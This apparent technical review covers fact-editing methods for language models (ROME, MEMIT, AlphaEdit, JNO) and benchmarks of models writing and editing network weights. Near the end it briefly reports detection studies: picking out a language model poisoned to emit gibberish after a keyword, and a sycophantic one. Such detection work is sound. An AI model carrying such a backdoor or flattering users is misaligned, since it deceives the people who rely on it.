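To use the formula, an editor needs k and v. Meng and colleagues compute k by averaging the activations at the last token of the subject's name across about 50 short random texts that end with that name. They use a gradient search to find v, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

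"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements written for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements did about as well on the original question but reduced the score for similar subjects to 40.4 percent.

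The edits also affect longer texts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie from a physicist to a medical researcher, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The vaccine is a reasonable guess for a famous medical researcher, but the edit didn't include it, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models make up such plausible details.

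ROME edits work in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model still needs a separate edit to name the Space Needle when someone asks about landmarks in Paris.

### Thousands of facts

ROME handles one fact at a time, and each new edit can disturb the earlier ones. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for a whole batch together:

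```
ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹
```

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between the new values and the current ones. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number that sets how much weight old memories get.

Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require the edited key to produce exactly the new value. If C₀ is the identity matrix in the earlier example, the edited key gets only half of the change and the unrelated key gets 0.3 of it. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because edits tend to be more robust when the changes to the weights are small. In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT measures the activations again after editing each layer.

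On GPT-J, ROME works well for about 10 successive edits and is clearly worse by 32. After 10,000 edits, the model ranked the new answer above the old one in 50.2 percent of cases with ROME, about the same as random choice, and in 98.9 percent with MEMIT. MEMIT reduced the score on questions about similar subjects from 83.5 to 73.7 percent.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, went further in protecting old facts. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀, find the directions that these keys hardly use, and build a projection P that removes everything else from an edit:

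```
ΔW P K₀ = 0,   so   (W + ΔW P) K₀ = W K₀
```

Suppose all the protected facts have keys along (1, 0), and the fact to change has the key (0.6, 0.8). The projection makes the edit ignore the first coordinate. To deliver the full change through the second coordinate alone, the edit has to multiply it by 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The key (1, 0) then doesn't move at all, but a key (0, 1) that was missing from the protected list moves by 1.25 times the intended change, further than the edited fact itself. (AlphaEdit also penalizes large edits, which limits this effect, and penalizes changes to facts it edited earlier.)

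The guarantee is only approximate in practice. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats those below a small threshold as free. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, in batches of 100, and compared the methods on CounterFact:

| Method | Prefers the new answer (%) | Reworded questions (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
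| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is far better here, although MEMIT alone scored 98.6 percent for new answers on GPT-J. But the model lost about 22 points on similar subjects. *LACUNA* reports a similar result for AlphaEdit, in which general knowledge survived but closely related details were lost.

### Decay over many edits

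*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 study of repeated ROME and MEMIT edits, found that both methods gradually erase earlier edits and disturb neighbouring facts until the model suddenly collapses. ROME erased almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested whether AlphaEdit avoids this. They confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the share of edits for which the model prefers the new answer:

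| Model | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models scored at chance on old facts as well as new ones. They may have run out of unused directions, but that makes GPT-J's recovery to 97.8 percent hard to explain, because more edits shouldn't repair the damage. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Other tests also showed damage. Llama3-8B's score on the MMLU exam fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, with much of the drop after the first 5,000.

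The edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, where they passed the tests that only compare probabilities. Replacing a faulty text-generation routine seemed to fix the unedited models' output but not the edited models'. The edits may therefore do harm that the usual scores don't show, though Suresh and Hariharan couldn't rule out another bug in the published code.

AlphaEdit also doesn't work on every model. It did well on Qwen2.5-3B, but on Gemma-2 the new answer won only 45 percent of the time. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect this breaks the formula's assumption that the output is added unchanged. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that model scored close to chance on the test before any editing, so the failure is weak evidence against the method.

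### Collapse after one edit

A single ROME edit can ruin a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three false facts in GPT2-XL. Edits that placed Sri Lanka to the south of Australia or made Paris the capital of Germany did no general harm, but one that placed China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text about 50-fold.

Earlier researchers had traced such collapses to the denominator in the ROME formula, (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. When it is very small, Λ is very large. In the two-dimensional example, changing k from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0) shrinks the denominator from 1 to 0.01. The unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) then receives six times the change intended for k, instead of 0.6 times. In the China edit, the denominator was about a thousand times below its normal range, and the size of the update was about a thousand times above its normal range.

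The danger arises when the subject is a single token at the start of the sentence, as in "China is located on the continent of". "Sri Lanka" starts its sentence but has more than one token, and "Germany" is one token but comes in the middle of "The capital of Germany is". Three chosen cases can't show how common collapse is, but they support the rule because Benz and colleagues picked facts that the earlier studies had not used. An editor can check the denominator before applying an edit and reject it if it is dangerous.

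### Consequences that do not follow

When the United States has a new president, it usually has a new first lady. A model that has learned only who the new president is may still name the previous president's wife as first lady. Researchers call an edit's effects on other facts ripple effects. Some are desirable, like the change of first lady, and others are harmful.

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, compared editing methods on RippleEdits, a benchmark of edits and follow-up questions. MEMIT got Llama-3-8B to state the new fact in 99.8 percent of cases, but the model correctly answered only 18.6 percent of questions about logical consequences. Fine-tuning on the single fact scored 19.2 percent on these questions, and low-rank fine-tuning scored 23.7 percent. Gradient training on one sentence, like MEMIT's formula-based edit, therefore mostly teaches the model that sentence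 and few of its consequences.

ChainEdit also writes an edit's logical consequences into the model. It extracts rules from Wikidata, a public database, such as that a person's mother is usually the father's spouse. When someone changes who a person's father is in the model, the program queries the model for the new father's spouse and changes the mother to match. This raised MEMIT's score on logical consequences from 18.6 to 58.7 percent, but its success on the original fact fell to 90.0 percent.

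Sometimes an edit request doesn't determine which other facts should change. If an edit makes Alice and Carol sisters, the model may need to change Alice's father to match Carol's, or Carol's to match Alice's. Both results are consistent, and no formula can determine which one the editor intended.

Dong and colleagues also defend editing against part of the criticism, pointing out that some questions in RippleEdits depend on knowledge the model may not have. Suppose an edit says that someone graduated from a certain university, and the question asks which city they studied in. If the model was already wrong about which city that university is in, it fails the question even though the edit worked and the reasoning was sound. Dong and colleagues propose leaving such questions out or supplying the missing fact in the prompt.

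### The best results of 2026

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) treats the desired and undesired ripple effects of an edit as one problem. Across five earlier methods on GPT-J, edits produced an average of 62.5 percent of the desired changes but also disturbed 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit produced more of the desired changes than ROME but also disturbed more of the facts that should have stayed the same.

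Their own method, JNO, lists related facts that should change and others that should not, and then chooses all the new values together. It avoids giving very different values to similar keys, and it limits the change for any key that lies close to a protected one. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, JNO refuses to make the edit. It refused 3.7 percent of requests, and the scores below count those requests too. The test consisted of 839 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of ten:

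| Score (%) | ROME | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 96.3 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| Logical consequences | 53.8 | 60.5 | 72.1 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 37.3 | 43.2 | 58.2 |
| Other names for the subject | 58.2 | 62.6 | 73.3 |
| Facts to keep, first test | 36.1 | 55.7 | 72.4 |
| Facts to keep, second test | 36.1 | 41.4 | 63.8 |

These are among the best results so far, but JNO still misses more than a quarter of the logical consequences. All the methods in this comparison received the related facts to edit along with the main one, which probably explains why even ROME scores far above the 18.6 percent that MEMIT scored without them. The higher scores largely reflect conclusions that the editing program worked out and wrote into the model, so they aren't evidence that the model has become better at drawing conclusions from a new fact.

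### How to test an edit

Two studies from 2025 argue that the usual tests make fact editing look much more successful than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat and scored the same edits twice. The usual evaluation gives the model the correct beginning of the answer while checking each following token, and it stops where the correct answer ends. If the answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model would have started with "Paris", it can still get credit for "Aires". The realistic evaluation lets the model write its own answer. On QAEdit, a set of ordinary questions, the success rates were as follows:

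| Method | Usual evaluation | Realistic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.611 |

The drop was smaller on other data. ROME fell from 0.964 to 0.741 on ZsRE, another set of questions, and from 0.996 to 0.836 on CounterFact. The edits still worked more than half the time in free conversation, but not with the near-perfect reliability of the standard scores. Fine-tuning lost about as much as direct editing did, so the drop reflects a weakness in the evaluation more than a flaw specific to direct editing.

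Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, make a more basic objection. They edited the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English and then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited model often answered "English" again. They also tried the reverse, editing with the negated statement and asking the positive question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the word from the edit after 2,000 edits with MEMIT:

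| Statement in the edit | Question | CounterFact (%) | ZsRE (%) | MQuAKE (%) | Wiki-Counterfact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is English | is … | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| is English | is not … | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| is not English | is not … | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| is not English | is … | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

In the last row, the editor told the model that a language was *not* hers. On three of the four datasets, the model then answered with that language about 80 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits link a name to a word through a shortcut, regardless of the sentence's meaning.

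The key-value view explains why this can happen. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edited layer therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and only later layers can adjust for the "not".

Liu and colleagues describe the failure as total on all four datasets, but in their own table for Wiki-Counterfact, the model gave the edited word after "is not" only 6.2 percent of the time. Their main tables also don't show how the unedited model completes negated sentences, so some of the failure may come from a general weakness with negation that the model already had before the edit.

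Their other test, which asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false, avoids this problem. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B completed CounterFact statements with the new answer 93.4 percent of the time, but labeled the same statements true only 37.3 percent of the time. After AlphaEdit edits, the figures were 86.0 and 31.2 percent. The right answer was always "true", so scores this far below 50 percent suggest that the model often labeled a statement false even though it had completed it with the new answer.

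Defenders of editing can fairly reply that Meng and colleagues built ROME to find out how a network recalls facts and never offered it as a practical way to update models. They said from the start that it handles one fact in one direction. Suresh and Hariharan's replication also reproduced AlphaEdit's published scores under the original conditions, so the dispute is mostly about what those scores mean.

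### Associations, beliefs and procedures

Someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Paris will also deny that it is in Seattle, include it in a list of Parisian landmarks, and go to France to see it. A fact edit changes what one layer, or a few, returns for one key. Questions that start from "Paris" or "Seattle" produce different keys, which the edit affects only by leaking. Leaking adds a multiple of the same vector to the outputs for nearby keys, without any inference about what else must be true.

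Even when the edited answer is right, the model may compute it in an unusual way. Benz and colleagues edited Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT2-XL and converted the residual stream into token scores after every layer. In the original model, "South" became the top candidate only around layer 42 of 48. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. This is one example, but it suggests that the edited model wasn't simply using its normal recall process with a new fact.

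*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an ICLR Blogposts essay without experiments, argues that in a neural network "a fact is not stored; it is enacted". That goes too far, since changing one layer can change the answers to many wordings of a question. But it describes well what an edit misses, because the old fact also depends on many computations that the edit didn't change, and some of them still produce the old answer.

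An editor can try to turn an association into something more like a belief by adding more associations, as ChainEdit and JNO do. Adding associations doesn't work for a procedure such as addition. A memory would need an entry for each of the million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, a hundred times as many as the 10,000 facts in the largest MEMIT test, and it would still have no entry for 1,000 + 1,000. A procedure computes its output from the input, by adding digits and carrying, so it also works for pairs nobody listed. Meng and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced MEMIT that it doesn't cover mathematical or procedural knowledge. A rank-one edit can still trigger a procedure if the rest of the network already contains the parts that carry it out, but storing a new value under a key doesn't create those parts.

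## Is writing a network from nothing easier than editing a trained one?

Language models are better at writing small networks from nothing than at changing trained ones, provided that someone could also write the new function as an ordinary program. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote networks that play simple games, including working parts that a rank-one edit can't create. In a large benchmark, it also edited and repaired hand-built networks with no scored failures. Nearly all its failures in that benchmark were on networks trained on data, usually data that Astra couldn't access.

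### Programs compiled into weights

Researchers have turned rules into weights since at least the 1990s. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) cites KBANN, a 1994 method that translated logical rules into a network's layout and starting weights. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains that Tracr was meant to provide test cases for interpretability. Researchers know how a compiled network works, so they can check whether a method for analysing networks gives the right answer.

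Writing weights can succeed where training fails. Lehmann also cites a finding about the Game of Life, a simulation in which fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A very small network can run it exactly, but training rarely finds the right weights in a network of that size.

A single ReLU neuron is enough for an exact AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Both inputs get a weight of 1, and the constant is −1:

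```
AND(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
```

For the inputs (1, 1), the total is 1. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 0, and for (0, 0) it is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani give a general recipe for a neuron that detects one pattern of bits. The weight is 1 where the pattern has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and the constant is 1 minus the number of 1s in the pattern. The detector for (1, 0, 1) is relu(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). Every wrong bit lowers the total by 1, so the detector outputs 1 for that pattern and 0 for all others. With one detector for each pattern that should give a "yes", a builder can make any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits.

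The same parts can override an existing network. Suppose a network's output h always lies between 0 and 9, and an editor wants it to be 5 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1. If p is the output of the AND gate, this does it:

```
new output = relu(h − 10p) + 5p
```

When p is 0, the result is h, as before. When p is 1, the first term becomes 0 and the result is 5. The editor doesn't need to know how the network computes h. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave Astra tasks of this kind with up to eight rules, and all 15 scored answers were correct for every possible input. So a precise new function can be added directly to an existing network, at least in this setting.

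It works because the inputs are bits and the rule specifies exactly when to act. If the inputs were 0.9 and 0.8, p would be 0.7, and a network with h = 4 would output 3.5, which is neither the old answer nor the new one. Features in a trained network are seldom exactly 0 or 1, and because of superposition a neuron may respond to several of them. To change the answer for pugs, an editor has to build the detector from these features. Astra tried this on photo classifiers by turning one neuron into a detector for a breed of cat or dog. Of the 21 attempts that used this method, 14 passed.

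### Games written from zero

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write networks for three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Every weight started at zero. Astra had to supply them all in a single reply, without running code or playing the game. For comparison, the researchers trained networks for 500 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Maier reports the scores:

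| Game | Astra's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Breakout was the only game Astra clearly won, and the trained baseline there is probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which well-tuned PPO scored about 679 on MinAtar Breakout, although its setup may have been different.

Astra left all but 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights at zero and used only 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and nothing in the network responds to the bricks. The weights into the second layer have values in the hundreds, so its neurons are either fully on or fully off, much like the gates above.

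For Go on a 9×9 board, Astra wrote a network with 1.5 million weights and could use Python. It built in standard Go concepts, such as how many free points a group of stones has and whether the group is one move from capture. The table shows how often it won, depending on whether Astra could test drafts of the network while writing:

| Opponent | No test runs (%) | 50 test runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
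| Two small PPO networks | 54–55 | 81–84 |
| PPO network of the same size, trained on 20.5 million games | 26–43 | 70–79 |

Takehi and colleagues didn't test the network against an established Go program, and they had Astra write only one network for each budget.

Maier describes these results as compilation, meaning that Astra designed an algorithm from familiar ideas about the game and translated it into weights. Maier considers this a real ability, but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. Maier also notes that the results weren't compared with the obvious baseline, the same strategy written as ordinary code.

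Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute supplied that baseline when they repeated the experiment. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also averaged 515 on a mirrored Breakout and an upside-down one that exist nowhere else. The network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either, so Astra was evidently not recalling a network from its training data. But all the models did better when they wrote a Python program instead of weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 580 on Breakout with a program and only about 31 with a network. Astra's networks scored half to two thirds as much as its programs. Models could therefore work out a good strategy before they could translate one into weights.

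Lehmann found a similar gap on 20 unpublished games, scoring each network on levels that its writer had not seen. With a fixed design of 57,000 weights, the best writer's networks solved 56 percent of these levels, while Python programs by the four strongest models solved 97 to 100 percent. When those four models could design their own networks, the networks solved 68 to 90 percent. Lehmann calls these networks programs in network form. In them, 93 percent of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

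Lehmann also used gradients to train the fixed network on the levels the writers had been shown, and it solved at most 11 percent of the new levels. But the writers could read the game's source code, which wasn't available to the training procedure, so this result doesn't prove that writing is the better method.

Training made Lehmann's fixed network worse, although one hope for written networks was that training could improve them further. The first PPO update removed most of the network's success, as did random noise of the same size. When Lehmann trained the best writer's network designs from a random start, they solved only 1 percent of levels.

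### Tasks without a program

Most tasks given to neural networks have no short program. Goworek and colleagues tested one such task by asking Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply and with no access to the images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars. Its three networks averaged 49.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0 percent, and a trained network of the same design reached 96.7 percent. Astra's networks recognized most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra had information about the general shape of a 9, but it lacked the information in the training images about how people's 9s vary.

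Knowledge written directly into a network is easier to edit than knowledge learned in training, though so far written networks hold less of it. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) let three language models design any network they liked for answering multiple-choice science questions. All three built a table with one fact per row and a fixed procedure for searching it. The best version, by Claude Opus 5.5, answered 54.4 percent of 3,530 questions correctly.

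Removing one written line from such a model changed only about one answer on average, far more precise than the fact edits in the previous section. But when Opus wrote the same facts into a transformer, it did worse than a keyword search of the original sentences, and edits no longer reliably left unrelated answers unchanged. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B answered 82.1 percent of the questions, so the design that is easiest to edit is also much less capable than this trained model.

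### Reading trained weights

Deliberately editing a trained network requires finding out what its weights do. Takehi and colleagues showed Astra the 17,253 weights of a trained network, without any tools, and it identified the game as Breakout with 99 percent confidence. It identified all four games in this test, and in another test it named the shapes that three small image-generating networks draw.

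A person can learn a lot about a game network from its first layer, where each input stands for one grid cell and one labeled type of object, such as the player or a moving obstacle. Goedecke plotted the sizes of this layer's weights as a heatmap with three lines of Python, and Breakout is recognizable from the row of strong weights where the paddle moves. Maier adds that the last layer of the image networks is already close to a picture of the shape.

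Goworek and colleagues confirmed that the models read the weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the four games correctly in every run, but did no better than chance with shuffled weights. The researchers then trained networks on new games to test how much the models could infer beyond the layout. In one, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its shots. Astra called this game Frogger all three times. It inferred that the goal was on the bottom row and that there were moving hazards, but never that the ship was firing them.

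For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game. But it incorrectly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. An editor who relied on that description to change how the player catches moles would have changed the wrong part of the network.

Networks written by a language model are much easier to read than trained ones. Two models independently translated the Breakout network Astra wrote back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tried. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models could analyse the weights with Python in this test but not with the new games. But the weights also differ greatly, with only 4 percent nonzero in Astra's network, while PPO training makes nearly all of them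 nonzero, mostly with small values.

Astra did worse on language models. Takehi and colleagues gave it versions of Gemma 3 270M and asked which one was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. Astra failed in all four attempts. Honnibal points out that it could use Python here but couldn't run the models. When it could also see which words the models' attention focused on in texts it chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

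Goworek and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of small language models. They had trained one model in each pair to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned text was mixed in throughout training. When the poisoned text appeared only in later fine-tuning, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did.

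*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* suggests how a model can identify a network correctly without following its computation. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as plain text. Some of the classifiers had been trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of pictures in ten classes. Outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 normally stand for vehicles in CIFAR-10, and the rest for animals. Opus found these two groups in the weights and named the dataset.

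The researcher then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus correctly grouped those four outputs but named them according to the usual order, so it mistook the airplane output for a bird. It also attributed networks trained on pictures of fast food to CIFAR-10. The study calls this kind of reading "local arithmetic plus dataset priors", meaning that Opus calculated correctly on the first and last layers but filled in the meaning from familiar datasets. The study used mostly single runs and did not test Astra, so Astra could still be better at reading weights.

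### WEBench

The most detailed comparison of writing and editing is WEBench, the benchmark that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's pug task comes from. It has 210 tasks in 56 families, covering ten kinds of work on weights. Each task has at least three scored instances, mostly with different networks.

Astra got one attempt at each instance, in a new conversation. It received a description and the weights, could write Python programs, and could run a network at most 50 times. It was not allowed to train a network or fit its answer to a network's outputs, and it got no feedback from the hidden test. Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 scored instances, or 83 percent. The last three columns of the table split the instances by what determines the right answer: the weights and the instructions alone, the weights plus a statistical rule in the instructions, or the network's behaviour on real data that Astra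 didn't have.

| Task | Passed | Weights alone | Weights and stated rule | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct a network | 104 of 126 (83%) | 85/85 | | 19/41 |
| Repair damage | 84 of 138 (61%) | 59/59 | | 25/79 |
| Edit behaviour | 38 of 58 (66%) | 15/15 | | 23/43 |
| Compress | 115 of 128 (90%) | 20/20 | 20/20 | 75/88 |
| Convert to another design | 226 of 236 (96%) | 130/130 | | 96/106 |
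| Merge networks | 215 of 233 (92%) | 55/55 | 70/70 | 90/108 |
| Adapt to changed inputs | 156 of 163 (96%) | 20/20 | 47/49 | 89/94 |
| Read a property | 125 of 186 (67%) | 40/40 | 20/20 | 65/126 |
| Diagnose a fault | 108 of 121 (89%) | 9/9 | 99/112 | |
| Verify a claim | 47 of 72 (65%) | 15/15 | | 32/57 |
| All | 1,218 of 1,461 (83%) | 448/448 | 256/271 | 514/742 |

Astra solved all 448 instances that the weights alone determine, including all the edits and repairs among them. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights. In the other two, it had to write a photo classifier from only the names of the two classes, a task for which there is no program.

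On tasks with learned weights, Astra failed 6 percent of the time when the answer didn't depend on unseen data and 31 percent when it did, so learned weights alone were not the main obstacle. The benchmark can't fully separate the effects of learned weights and unseen data, because every task that supplies weights and depends on unseen data uses learned weights.

In 34 of the 126 instances in the first row, Astra had to write a new last layer for a trained classifier, and it passed 14. It passed 90 of the other 92, where it didn't have to build on a trained network. So writing new weights was also hard when they had to work with learned ones.

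In one of these last-layer tasks, Astra had to merge each pair of similar breeds into a single class. It went wrong by giving each new class the average, or nearly the average, of the two old rows of weights. Suppose one breed has the weights (6, 0) for dark ears and stripes, and the other has (0, 6). A photo of the first breed, with features (1, 0), used to score 6. The averaged row (3, 3) scores it only 3, so a rival class with a score of 4 now wins. Taking the larger of each pair of weights instead gives (6, 6), and the photo still scores 6. This works because the features are never negative.

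Astra submitted ten attempts without running any of them, and all ten failed. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra in one added sentence that the features are never negative, it found the better rule on its own and passed eight of ten.

Repairs show the same contrast between built and learned networks. In one family of tasks, Astra had to repair a hand-built network after four to nine of its neurons were overwritten. The network's output stays the same when certain inputs are swapped, and its undamaged neurons form matching groups, so Astra could identify the damaged neurons and reconstruct the missing group members exactly. It passed all 34 scored instances. In another family, Astra had to undo training on wrongly labeled photos. It could tell from the weights roughly which way to correct them but not how far, and it usually corrected too little. It passed 13 of 36.

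An editor who lacks the training data can sometimes recover information about it from the weights. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier to photos in which 3 to 7 of the 12 colour values in every block of four pixels had been deleted, without seeing any photos. The classifier stored how much the output of each of its 96 first-layer filters had varied during training. From these figures, Astra wrote 96 equations for the 78 unknown numbers that describe how the colour values vary together. It solved them, used the solution to make the first layer estimate the deleted values, and passed 49 of 50 instances.

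The scoring rules somewhat inflate the overall pass rate. A miss counts as a failure only if someone has shown that an allowed method solves that instance. This avoids penalizing Astra for impossible tasks, but it leaves out 149 misses, and counting them would lower the pass rate from 83 to 76 percent. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also added tasks while investigating Astra's failures, so the benchmark isn't a representative sample.

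The networks in WEBench are small, with at most about 400,000 learned weights, and none is a language model, so the benchmark can't show how well Astra edits a model like Qwen. Their small size does make the failures more informative, because the networks can't have been too large to edit.

Newer models may also overcome these failures. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave newer models 30 instances from the tasks where Astra had done worst. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, compared with 13 for the original Astra. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photos, it passed 14 and the original passed 1. Choosing Astra's worst results exaggerates the improvement, because some of them were probably bad luck. Even so, better reasoning evidently overcame much of the difficulty with learned weights in small networks.

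### WeightBench

*WeightBench* includes larger networks, up to language models with seven billion weights. It has 42 tasks, and its score for an edit takes the damage into account:

```
score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × size) × (1 − 0.1 × computing)
```

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and the damage is the drop on a test of other abilities. Size and computing are the shares of the allowed budgets that the editor used. An edit that achieves 60 percent of the possible gain, lowers other abilities by 10 percentage points and uses half of both budgets scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.43. These are the average scores of the two strongest models:

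| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Write a network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Patch a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognize an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compress without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Both models scored much higher at writing than at patching. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is probably larger than the table shows, because it skipped four tasks about reasoning loops in language models. Opus scored zero on one of those tasks, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored zero on three.

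Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. The written networks are small controllers and game players, while many of the patches are for language models. The benchmark's developers showed that their tasks have solutions, but for half of the tasks they used information or methods that the models didn't have, such as gradient training. A low score on one of those tasks doesn't prove that the model missed a solution it could have found. The scores are also lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating count as zero until a person reviews them.

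The tasks about impossible edits mix requests that no small edit should be able to satisfy with requests that are merely difficult. The language model has to decide from the weights whether the network being edited lacks an ability or the ability is only blocked. All three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse. A language model asked to add a function may therefore keep editing when it should refuse, or give up when only one obstacle is in the way. However, the developers based the correct answers on the assumption that an edit is impossible if it needs knowledge the network never learned.

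## Can an edit install a function the network did not have?

An edit can give a small network a behaviour it never showed, and some edits do this by writing a new computation into neurons the network hardly used. But nearly all the successful edits connect the new behaviour to representations that training had already produced. In two experiments, the network lacked suitable representations. The edit in one added an operation that the rest of the network could barely use, and the edit in the other did worse than a simple standard method.

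### Curve detectors and a car controller

Researchers wrote parts of a vision network by hand before they did the same with language models. InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains neurons that respond to curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons from simpler ones for lines and edges. They then wrote a short program that used the same ideas to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of a new network. The handwritten neurons responded much like the trained ones to curves of many sizes and orientations.

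The curve detectors show that people who understand a learned function well enough can write it again from scratch. But InceptionV1 could already detect curves, so the detectors aren't an example of adding a new function.

An experiment by Takehi and colleagues comes closer. A network with about 172,000 weights drives a simulated car that must back up and then jump over a strip on the ground. The trained network failed in all 256 test episodes. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failed episode, and had to reply with new weights without writing code or running the network. It changed about 6,000 weights (3.5 percent), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

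The repaired controller had no failures in 1,024 episodes, so its true failure rate is very probably below 0.3 percent, and the repair clearly worked. But Maier points out that this is still one edit on one task. Hennara and colleagues later gave the same problem to Claude Opus 5.5, which repaired the controller by changing only 387 weights. This second success makes luck a less likely explanation and shows that the controller can be repaired without most of Astra's changes.

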